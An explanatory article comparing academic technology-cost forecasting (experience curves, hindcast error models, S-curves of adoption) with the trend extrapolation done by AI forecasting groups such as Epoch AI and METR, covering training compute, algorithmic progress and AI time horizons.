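# AI forecasting groups and academic technology forecasting research

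## Two research communities that forecast technology

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a technology will appear, how well it will perform, what it will cost and how quickly people will adopt it. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), an advisory report from the US National Research Council, uses a definition that covers machines, materials, techniques and processes. Governments and companies want these predictions because they must commit money to research, factories and power stations years before they see the results.

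Two research communities now make numerical predictions about technology. Academic technology forecasting is university research on the cost, performance and spread of technologies, published mainly in journals and working papers. It goes back to the aircraft factories of the 1920s. AI forecasting groups, which have all appeared since 2014, are organisations whose main work is measuring and predicting the progress of artificial intelligence. They are usually nonprofits outside universities, and they publish mostly on their own websites and as preprints.

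### From aircraft costs to an academic field

In 1936 T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes". He had been studying how cost varied with quantity since 1922, as Colasuonno (1967) noted in a US Air Force master's thesis, *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*. Wright found that the average labour needed per aircraft fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. In a worked example from the US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation*, the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each and that average falls 10% with each doubling, so the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Economists and engineers now call this pattern the experience curve, or Wright's law.

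According to Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012), military procurement officers had been using the idea for at least a decade before Wright described it. Thompson adds that Wright took care not to call his result a learning curve. That was sensible, because workers' practice is only one source of the saving. Managers also reorganise the work and engineers change the design, and Colasuonno could find no clear way to tell how much of the saving came from each. Forecasters can use the pattern without knowing its cause, but they may then not know when it will stop.

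Analysts soon began to ask how accurately the curves predicted. Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, tested average curves for the whole industry and for broad types of airframe. According to Colasuonno, these had an average error of 25% over the first thousand aircraft. Curves fitted to a particular manufacturer's past data did little better, at 22%. The Oxford researchers described below later focused mainly on measuring the error of forecasting methods, as Alchian had done.

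A separate line of work grew out of military planning. The National Research Council report traces modern technology forecasting to 1945, when a committee under the aerodynamicist Theodore von Karman wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. The committee relied on its members' judgement to survey what the war had produced and suggest what to research next. RAND later developed the Delphi method, a more orderly way to gather expert opinion through rounds of anonymous questionnaires.

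*Technological Forecasting in Perspective*, an October 1966 article in *Management Science*, reports that government and industrial leaders were increasingly using the term "technological forecasting" but agreed little about what it meant. A year later the OECD, a group of industrial democracies, published a 401-page survey with the same main title (Jantsch, 1967).

*Technological Forecasting and Its Application to Engineering Materials* (1971), a National Materials Advisory Board report to the US Department of Defense, describes the field when it was young. Its committee thought that forecasting had acquired some marks of a new discipline, including jargon that outsiders could not follow. Few universities taught it, and most of those that did put the course in the business school. A more lasting problem, the committee found, was that reliable figures over time often did not exist, even for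 mature technologies. Anyone who wanted to plot a trend had to collect numbers from widely scattered sources. The committee asked the department to pay for a study of how to gather and keep such data.

The field's journal, *Technological Forecasting*, first appeared in 1969. Its editors soon renamed it *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* because they thought nobody could forecast technology and social change separately. In *Academic landscape of Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, Kajikawa, Mejia and colleagues (2022) counted 6,214 articles in the journal by August 2022 and grouped 4,764 of them into clusters based on citations between them. The cluster on technology assessment, forecasting and measurement has only 282 articles, with an average publication date of about 1991. A cluster on digitalisation, which covers smart cities, crowdfunding and social media, has 513,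 with an average date of 2016.

Zhu and Cunningham (2021), in *Unveiling the Knowledge Structure of Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, describe a similar history by decade. Researchers introduced all the main methods between the 1950s and the 1970s and have since applied them to new subjects, from microelectronics in the 1980s to climate and sustainability after 2010. Researchers who fit curves to cost data are therefore a small part of what universities call technology forecasting. They also publish elsewhere, in economics, energy and general science journals.

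### Oxford, Santa Fe and MIT

Much of the recent curve-fitting comes from three places. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond work at the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford (INET Oxford). Farmer also has a post at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, which studies complex systems. Béla Nagy assembled a database there of performance curves, which show how a technology's cost or performance changes with time, production or another input. At MIT, Christopher Magee and his co-authors measured rates of improvement across many products, including some unrelated to computing.

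Their results broadened an older observation by Gordon Moore of Intel, who had predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under the generalised Moore's law, technologies of all kinds fall in cost or improve in performance by a constant percentage each year, and that percentage varies by technology. Wright's law differs in that the performance curve is plotted against cumulative production instead of time.

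Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, show how widely rates of price change can differ between technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Electricity from nuclear plants in the United States became two or three times as expensive. The price of solar panels fell by a factor of roughly 2,330, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars.

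Farmer and Lafond investigated the objection that cost trends might change, with solar becoming more expensive and coal becoming cheaper. For 53 technologies, they used only the earlier cost records to forecast later costs that were already known. This is called a hindcast, and the size of its errors shows how much to trust a new forecast. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) examined the same question for Wright's law in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, using data on 51 products and technologies.

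### The AI forecasting groups

AI Impacts, which Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started in 2014, is the oldest of the groups. It conducts large surveys of AI researchers and publishes essays on how past technologies developed. Metaculus, which started in 2015, runs a website where anyone can assign a probability to a future event, and it scores the forecasters once the outcome is known. Unlike the other groups, it is a company, a public-benefit corporation, though it too has relied partly on grants.

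Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine-learning models, and it became an organisation after their 2022 paper on computing trends attracted readers. Its profile of itself, *Making sense of AI*, describes databases of models, chips, data centres and investment, tests of new models, and studies of AI's economic effects. Donors support the organisation, which also does commissioned work for companies and governments.

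In a 2024 interview with Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, described how the group began. He was frustrated that people discussed AI progress without numbers, so he and Pablo Villalobos went through about a hundred important papers and recorded each model's size and the resources used to train it.

They were most interested in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sevilla estimated that it grew about fourfold a year for notable models. Developers often keep the figure secret, so Epoch has to estimate it. For Google's Gemini Ultra, its staff made one estimate from the chips that Google probably had and the likely length of the training run. They made another by comparing the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, with those of models whose compute they already knew. Both methods gave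 around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Sevilla warned that the answer could be wrong by a factor of five.

Models improve partly because they use more compute and partly because researchers find better designs and training methods. These reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, which is called algorithmic progress. Epoch estimated that for language models, the compute needed fell by a factor of about three a year. Sevilla gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reckoned had cost about $100,000 to train in 2019. Five years later, Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700. The cost fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, but some of the saving came from cheaper computing, so the example overstates algorithmic progress.

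METR began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, and became independent at the end of 2023. It tests what AI models can do unaided. It is best known for the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR is funded by donations.

The Forecasting Research Institute, launched in 2022 with the psychologist Philip Tetlock as chief scientist, organises forecasting tournaments and studies how to get good probabilities from experts. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has made grants to the institute and to AI Impacts, Metaculus and Epoch AI. The field is small enough that this donor's priorities may well have influenced which questions researchers study.

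The AI Futures Project is the youngest group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded it in 2024, and private donors fund it. It writes detailed scenarios, of which *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, reached the widest audience. Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario in about 2021. Filan recalled looking it up and finding that its best model of 2024 took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the same number that Epoch later gave for Gemini Ultra. The match is striking, but it is only one prediction, and Epoch's number is uncertain.

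### Different questions, different evidence

Academic forecasters mostly predict what a technology, often an energy source, will cost at a given date. With price data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also estimated the chance that solar would be cheaper than a competing technology by a given year. Other work in the same tradition studies how technologies spread, and in August 2026 INET Oxford issued a paper on how predictable that spread is.

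AI forecasting groups study one technology, and they often ask when it will reach a given capability. Someone forecasting the price of solar panels can extend a trend line and read off a number in dollars, but someone forecasting when AI will be able to do an office worker's job must also decide what point on the line would amount to doing the job. Past data can help estimate the line's slope but are much less useful for choosing that point.

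Studying many technologies also makes it easier to estimate forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond assume that all 53 of their technologies follow the same kind of random process, each with its own average rate and volatility. Errors in forecasting one technology can then help show how large the errors for another might be. This is useful because many of their series had only 15 or 20 data points. An AI group that relies on AI data alone can't pool errors across technologies, but it has more detailed data. Epoch tracks individual models and the chips and money behind them, while Farmer and Lafond's method deliberately uses only a technology's past costs. If spending on AI were about to slow, Epoch's data might show it early, while a method based only on past prices would reflect the change only afterward.

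The communities also differ in how they publish. In peer review, a journal's editor sends a manuscript to outside specialists, called referees, who criticise it and advise on whether to publish it. A working paper is a draft that a university or institute issues in its own series, often before any journal has considered it. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. The same work can appear in several forms. INET Oxford issued Lafond (2025), *Forecasting technological progress*, a review of a decade of its own research, as a working paper in March 2025, and Lafond revised it that December. The Santa Fe Institute's press has also published the work as a book chapter.

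Some people and institutions belong to both communities. Tetlock is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute. Neil Thompson, who directs the FutureTech research group at MIT, co-wrote Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress in language models. Farmer now leads an Oxford programme that covers AI as well as energy. Members of one community also read the other's work. The *Technological forecasting* page on LessWrong, an online forum where many people interested in AI forecasting write, recommends Nagy's database of performance curves. It also warns that an exponential curve looks just like the early part of a curve that later levels off.

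## How experience-curve research forecasts a technology and measures its own error

Wright's law and the generalised Moore's law each take one line of algebra. Wright's law is

c = a·x⁻ᵇ

where c is the cost of a unit, x is cumulative production (every unit made so far), a sets the starting level and b, the experience exponent, measures how strongly cost responds to production. The generalised Moore's law is

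c = c₀·e⁻ᵏᵗ

where t is time in years, c₀ is the cost at the start and k is the annual rate of decline.

Doubling cumulative production x multiplies a product's cost by 2⁻ᵇ, so if the cost falls 20% with each doubling, 2⁻ᵇ = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. If the 1,000th unit costs $100, the 2,000th costs $80, the 4,000th $64 and the 8,000th $51.20. Each further 20% drop takes twice as many additional units as the one before, so a new product gets cheaper much faster than an old one made at the same pace. Studies of aircraft made the 20% figure familiar, but Lafond and colleagues think it almost certainly reflects which products the early researchers happened to study. In their data, the cost falls per doubling by about 5% for wind turbines, 23% for solar modules and 38% for DRAM computer memory.

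The two laws look like rival explanations, but Devendra Sahal, who studied technical change, pointed out in 1979 that they often give the same curve. Suppose cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, so that x = x₀·eᵍᵗ. Putting this into Wright's law gives

c = a·x₀⁻ᵇ·e⁻ᵇᵍᵗ

which is Moore's law with k = b·g. If cumulative production of the product above doubles every three years, g is 0.23 and k is 0.074, a fall of about 7% a year. Nobody could tell from that record which law was at work. The forecasts separate only when production changes pace. If it began to double every two years, Wright's law would predict a fall of nearly 11% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7%.

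### Six formulas tested on 62 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared these two laws with four other formulas that researchers had proposed.

| Formula | What cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production one year earlier |
| Goddard | Annual production (economies of scale) |
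| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Cumulative and annual production |
| Nordhaus | Cumulative production and time |

The researchers used 62 series of cost and production data, each covering 10 to 39 years, for chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and a few other products, such as beer. They tested every formula by hindcasting from successive past years, and scored each forecast by the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual cost. On that scale, a forecast of twice the actual cost counts as the same error for a cheap chemical as for an expensive machine.

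Nordhaus's formula was eliminated early because it fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on data it had not seen, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The other five performed similarly, though Goddard's formula was worse at short forecast horizons (the time between the last data point and the date being predicted), and Moore's law and the formula of Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen were somewhat worse at long ones. Wright's law performed best, but its lead over Moore's law was only borderline statistically significant.

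Errors grew with the forecast horizon. The square root of the logarithmic error rose linearly, by about 2.5 percentage points for each additional year. Using data ending in 2009, the researchers predicted that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The expected error is a factor of two after 11 years and more than a factor of five after 21. These ranges show the typical error, so the true cost could well fall outside them.

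Differences in error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws used to forecast them.

Sahal's argument explains the near tie. Cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every series, and when Nagy and colleagues measured b directly, it nearly matched k/g. Telling the laws apart requires technologies whose production did not grow exponentially, and the database had too few of them.

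### A margin of error for Moore's law

Nagy and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated any departure from it as temporary. A drawback of this method is that their solar forecast began with a sudden drop back to the line, because prices had recently risen above it, partly due to expensive materials.

Farmer and Lafond replaced the line with a random walk with drift. If y is the natural logarithm of cost, then

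yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

A random walk with drift models this year's log cost as last year's plus a constant drift μ, which is negative for an improving technology, and a random shock n. The standard deviation of the shocks, K, measures the technology's volatility. Each shock shifts the whole future path, so the cost doesn't tend to return to its old trend. On average this version forecast more accurately than the fitted line, especially over short horizons.

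The forecast starts from the latest cost and extends the average of the last m yearly changes τ years ahead. This average is the estimated drift, and it depends only on the first and last points of the window because the values in between cancel. The forecast can be wrong for two reasons.

One is that new shocks will arrive. There are τ of them, each with variance K², and because they are independent their variances add up to K²τ. The other is that the estimated drift is slightly off. It is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast repeats that same mistake every year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two parts add:

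error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The two parts are equal when τ = m. When the forecast reaches further ahead than the record reaches back, the part due to not knowing the true trend is larger. For a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, the bracket is 20 + 80 = 100, so the standard deviation of the error is ten times K. With 33 yearly changes, it is less than six times K. K is also an estimate, and with few data points this makes large errors more common than a normal distribution allows, so the errors should follow the wider Student t distribution.

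Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They dropped nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, among others. This selection used hindsight, because a forecaster in 1960 could not have known that nuclear power would fail the test. The results therefore describe errors for technologies that did improve. Many of the 53 are also bulk chemicals whose records stop around 1972. Farmer and Lafond found that the basic results held when they removed various parts of the data.

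They set m at a very low value, 5, so that even short series would give many test forecasts. With horizons of up to 20 years, this produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size at every horizon.

Farmer and Lafond attribute this to autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's surprise to carry over into the next. If one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, shocks accumulate instead of partly cancelling. Some of the autocorrelation may come from the way costs are recorded, because many records give the average cost over a year, and averaging a random walk creates autocorrelation. In the revised model, each yearly change is μ + vₜ + θvₜ₋₁, where μ is the average yearly change, v is a fresh shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. For long records and long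 horizons, the carryover multiplies the error variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²).

The researchers used one value of θ for all technologies because the series were too short to estimate it separately for each. They chose 0.63, which raises the variance by a factor of about 1.9, because it matched the observed errors. This is the weakest step in the argument. The average of the values estimated from the individual series was only 0.25, which their statistical tests rejected as too low, and they acknowledge that θ probably varies by technology. Still, adjusting this single number made the predictions match the observed errors at nearly all of 20 horizons, which was not guaranteed.

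In their main test, Farmer and Lafond pooled the errors from all technologies and horizons, dividing each by the technology's estimated volatility and by the growth factor for its horizon. If the theory is right, a one-year error for milk and a 15-year error for transistors should then come from the same Student distribution. Because the forecasts overlap in time, their errors are not independent, and ordinary significance tests would be misleading. The researchers instead simulated 10,000 datasets from the model and made the same forecasts from each. The real errors departed from the Student distribution no more than the simulated ones did, but they departed far more when θ was set to zero.

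At longer horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though the bias was not statistically significant at horizons up to 11 years, and few series were long enough to test beyond that. Fitting the model to more years of data reduced the errors about as much as it would if each technology's rate of improvement were constant, which favours using all the available history. Farmer and Lafond also found, unexpectedly, that technologies that improve faster are less predictable. A straight line relating volatility to the rate of improvement explained 87% of the variation in volatility.

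In their solar forecast, the correction raises the chance that module prices will be no lower in 2030 than in 2013 from little more than 1% to the 5% they published. Modules had a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15 and 33 yearly changes on record. Over those 17 years the expected change is −1.7 log points (a log point is a factor of about 2.72), which takes the price from $0.82 to about $0.15 per watt. The simple formula gives a standard deviation of 0.76 log points. Setting θ to 0.63 raises it to 1.03, which accounts for the higher chance.

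### The same treatment for Wright's law

Lafond and colleagues applied the same method to Wright's law. In their model, the yearly change in log cost equals the experience exponent times the yearly change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. They used 51 of the 53 technologies, excluding DNA sequencing because it had no production data and electric cookers because their production had not grown.

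The new error variance is

σ²(τ + F²/P)

where σ is the volatility that remains after allowing for production, F is the total growth in log cumulative production over the forecast period and P is the sum of the squared yearly growth rates in the past. If cumulative production grows at a steady rate r, then F = rτ and P = mr², and the bracket becomes τ + τ²/m again. Sahal's result therefore applies to the errors as well as to the forecasts.

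The formula also shows that Wright's law could do better if production had surged and slumped in the past, because P would be larger and the exponent easier to estimate. But cumulative production rarely varies that much, because a running total smooths out yearly ups and downs. Lafond and colleagues calculated that if production grows at rate g with random fluctuations, the variance of growth in cumulative production is tanh(g/2) times the variance of growth in yearly production. At 10% annual growth, that is about 5%.

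In the hindcasts, Wright's law and Moore's law mostly erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's law was slightly more accurate at the longest horizons, but there were few forecasts that long. The researchers also gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would have to predict. Moore's law is therefore simpler for forecasting cost at a given date, and nearly as accurate. For solar modules, both laws predicted that cost would fall by 0.121 log points a year.

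Other researchers have found a clearer difference between the laws, but they disagree about which is more accurate. Lafond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Alberth in which experience curves were far more accurate than time trends. They also cite work by Magee and co-authors that favours Moore's law, because costs fell exponentially for technologies whose experience, measured by patents, had not grown exponentially.

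The choice between the two laws matters most to governments. A subsidy that increases production will lower costs sooner if production causes costs to fall, but if costs fall with time regardless, it only buys more units at today's price. Hindcasts in which the two laws perform equally well can't show whether production causes the fall.

### Does production cause the savings?

In *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, the climate economist William Nordhaus (2014) argued that building experience curves into energy and climate policy models creates serious problems. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) set out his argument as a small model.

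Cost falls for two reasons in this model: at a rate s because of outside progress, such as better materials from other industries, and by learning, with a true exponent b. Demand grows at rate d for reasons of its own, and it also responds to price: each 1% fall in cost raises sales by ε%. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production and credits the whole decline to learning will measure an exponent of

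(s + b·d)/(ε·s + d)

Now suppose there is no learning, so b = 0. Let outside progress cut costs by 4% a year, let ε be 1 and let demand grow by 8.5% a year on its own. The falling cost adds 4 percentage points to output growth, bringing it to 12.5% a year, and the measured exponent is 0.04/0.125 = 0.32. The researcher would report the classic 20% saving per doubling for a product whose makers had learned nothing.

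When production grows exponentially, time and cumulative production rise almost together, so a regression that includes both can't separate their effects. In Nordhaus's estimates, adding a time trend changed some learning coefficients more than tenfold. Nagy and colleagues had to discard a combined formula that contained the same two variables.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for a period in which production had not followed price or grown smoothly, and chose American arms manufacture in the Second World War. Military needs largely determined demand, and a War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output rose steeply and later fell. Monthly production of Ford's M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per vehicle kept falling, so cost seemed to follow cumulative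 production rather than the monthly rate.

They assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series on the labour needed to build aircraft, ships and vehicles, including 23 from Ford's archives. The second gives early and late wartime costs for 523 products, taken partly from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives. The third has ten contract price indices, and they used seven of them in the main regressions. For each dataset, they estimated the effects of experience and a time trend together.

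| Data | Saving per doubling, allowing for time | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series | 14% | 33% |
| Unit cost, 523 products | 4% | 60% |
| Contract price indices | 7% | 54% |

The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concluded that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Nordhaus was right that simple experience curves overstate how much learning lowers costs, but on this evidence learning does lower them, and a large surge in demand would make them fall faster.

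Of the three datasets, the labour data support this most strongly, and their result survived most of the checks. In the price indices, the effect of experience was no longer statistically significant once the regression included time, and it disappeared when each index had its own time trend. The time trend in the labour data is suspiciously fast, though, at about 29% a year. Ordinary progress across an economy is much slower, so the trend may include the effect of new machinery that factories installed during the war.

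Mishina studied the Seattle plant where Boeing built the B-17 bomber during the war and found that productivity stopped rising when production slowed, which the running total of units built can't explain. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found that this pattern did not hold across their larger sample. They also warn that the effect of experience varied greatly between products, and that wartime factories mostly built fixed designs. Solar manufacturers keep changing their product, so the wartime figures may not apply to them.

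### Forecasting adoption with S-curves

Predicting a cost in 2050 with Wright's law requires a forecast of production up to 2050, and exponential growth eventually gives absurd numbers if extended far enough. The spread of a technology usually follows an S-curve, slow at first, then rapid, then level as the market fills. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues tested how well such curves predict, using 120 mature technologies from canals to mobile phones (*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, INET Oxford working paper, August 2026).

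They describe growth with an equation known as the Bertalanffy–Richards curve:

growth per year = k·Y·[1 − (Y/L)ᵝ]

Y is the amount in use, L is the ceiling it will reach, k is the early growth rate and β sets the shape of the curve. While Y is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential, but the bracket shrinks toward zero as Y approaches L. With β = 1 this is the logistic curve, a symmetrical curve that grows fastest at half the ceiling. The Gompertz curve, a related formula, grows fastest at 37% of the ceiling. The best overall value was β = 2/3, which puts the fastest growth at about 46% of the ceiling.

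Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), includes an earlier version of the paper as a chapter and explains the method at length. The researchers found 1,362 series and narrowed them to 120 that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, so that the outcome was known. After they rescaled each technology for its own speed, size and date, a single curve explained 93% of the variation. They then made hindcasts, forecasting later data from early points on the curves. Once a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median forecast error was within a factor of two, even decades ahead, though only 68 of the 120 had enough early data for that test.

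S-curve forecasts are hardest to make early on, when they would be most useful, because early data show little about where growth will stop. In simulations, Wagenvoort found that standard fitting methods set the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist until 30% of the curve is visible. The working paper instead uses Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it as data come in, so the range stays wide where the data are weak. Wagenvoort and colleagues forecast that solar power will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050, with a median of about 85, and wind between 4 and 17. (A petawatt-hour is a trillion kilowatt-hours, and the world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity in 2024.) The ranges are meant to contain the outcome nine times in ten. Wind's range is much narrower because its growth has already begun to slow.

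The reliability of these ranges depends on the 120 technologies, all of which succeeded. A technology that stalled at 2% of its expected market would never have entered the sample. The researchers also took the value of β from the complete histories and widened their prediction ranges to fit the errors they had seen, so the test was not fully independent. However, leaving out one technology at a time barely changed the widening. In an earlier talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Farmer also described S-curves as remarkably universal, using 47 technologies and the Gompertz curve. The later work found that Gompertz forecasts are consistently too low and preferred a different curve.

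An S-curve summarises how adoption has gone but doesn't explain why. A curve drawn through a few early points and extended smoothly to a ceiling can make a contested political process look inevitable. Shortages of materials held solar power back in the 2000s, and policy in Germany and China later sped it up. The forecast range allows for disturbances of about that size. But because the method uses only past adoption, it can't be used to estimate how much less solar power there would be if a government ended a subsidy.

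## How AI forecasting groups extrapolate trends

AI forecasting groups usually plot the logarithm of some measure of AI against the date, draw a straight line through the points and extend it. They seldom fit S-curves. Their method applies the generalised Moore's law to a new quantity. The groups differ from Farmer and Lafond mainly in how few years of data they have and how they calculate their margins of error.

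### METR's time horizon

AI ability has no natural unit comparable to the price per watt of solar panels, and a benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Their 170 tasks include 66 single steps that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, 97 tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours, and seven machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, except for 21 tasks whose length they had to estimate.

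Each model then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1/[1 + (t/h)ˢ]

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and s measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than h. If it is five times shorter, s is about 0.86, and a model with a horizon of 110 minutes should succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and 20% of nine-hour tasks.

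Finally, they regressed the logarithm of h on each model's release date. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days on the fitted line.

The 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days. It comes from a bootstrap, which draws a new random sample from the existing tasks and runs, repeats the whole calculation, and records how much the answer changes, in this case over 10,000 rounds. The slope is more certain than any one model's horizon because an unusually easy set of tasks raises all the horizons together, with little effect on the slope.

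ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, came to the same view after allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the spread between people. With a seven-month doubling time, an error of that size would shift a forecast date by a little over eight months. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the slope, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this.

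Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined the unit of measurement in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without disputing the exponential trend. Unlike Moore's transistor count, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, they found that tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

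A horizon also depends on whose time METR counts. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the models' performance matched the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire two hours.

METR posts new results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also explains the choice of curve. An exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Fitting a logistic curve requires estimating a ceiling, and because growth has shown no sign of slowing, tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates. Wagenvoort had the same difficulty with technologies early in their spread.

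The trend has since steepened. METR (2026) enlarged the task suite to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A forum post on that update, *METR Time Horizons*, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the larger suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks, on which public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is also about tenfold a year.

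A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, far below the original interval of 166 to 240 days. The bootstrap measured how precisely the data determined the average slope from 2019 to 2025, but it could not show whether the slope would change. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 already lay above the line, and they attributed most of their uncertainty about the future to changes in the trend and to differences between their tasks and real work.

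The slope strongly affects their best-known forecast, the date when AI can do software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030 (the paper's introduction gives mid-2031 as the end). Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 167 hours in about September 2027, and the old doubling time gives 167 hours in about May 2028. Both dates fall before the interval begins, although Kwa and colleagues had said 2027 was likely if the faster trend of 2024–2025 continued.

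Even forecasters who knew about the acceleration found it hard to account for. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher describes forecasting what the longest horizon would be at the end of 2026. The record at the time of the forecast was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a forecast of somewhat less than 20 hours. The researcher raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent pace was the true trend, but soon judged even that too low.

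### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Training compute is a physical quantity, so Epoch AI's trend avoids the problem of choosing a unit. Epoch plots the logarithm of each model's estimated compute against its publication date and fits a line, which gives the roughly fourfold yearly growth that Sevilla described. Errors in individual estimates have a limited effect on the fitted growth rate because compute that grows fourfold a year grows about a millionfold in a decade. If the line were drawn through only the first and last points of that decade, and the last estimate were five times too high, the true rate would be 3.4-fold a year instead of fourfold. Fitting the line to many models reduces the error further, unless the estimates are all wrong in the same direction.

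The choice of years and models can cause larger errors. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated that the compute used in AI training had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. Extending that trend for six years while compute actually grew fourfold a year would have overestimated compute by a factor of several hundred. Epoch's founders found in 2022 that growth had sped up around 2010, when deep learning took off, so a line fitted to the whole history of computing would have underestimated growth after that.

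Algorithmic progress is harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch and MIT estimated it in 2024 from more than 200 results on standard tests of text prediction, covering 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the year, and treated the year's effect as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. This is equivalent to falling by a factor of 2.8 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

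That interval is wide partly because newer models were usually also bigger, which makes the effects of time and compute hard to separate. Sahal described the same problem with time and cumulative production.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used another method to estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. They examined two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. They estimated that ten times the compute, with the same algorithms, multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. The time horizon of the leading models was then growing about 3.4-fold a year, which would have required nearly 15 times as much compute each year if algorithms had not improved. Actual compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so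 better algorithms must have contributed a further factor of between three and four.

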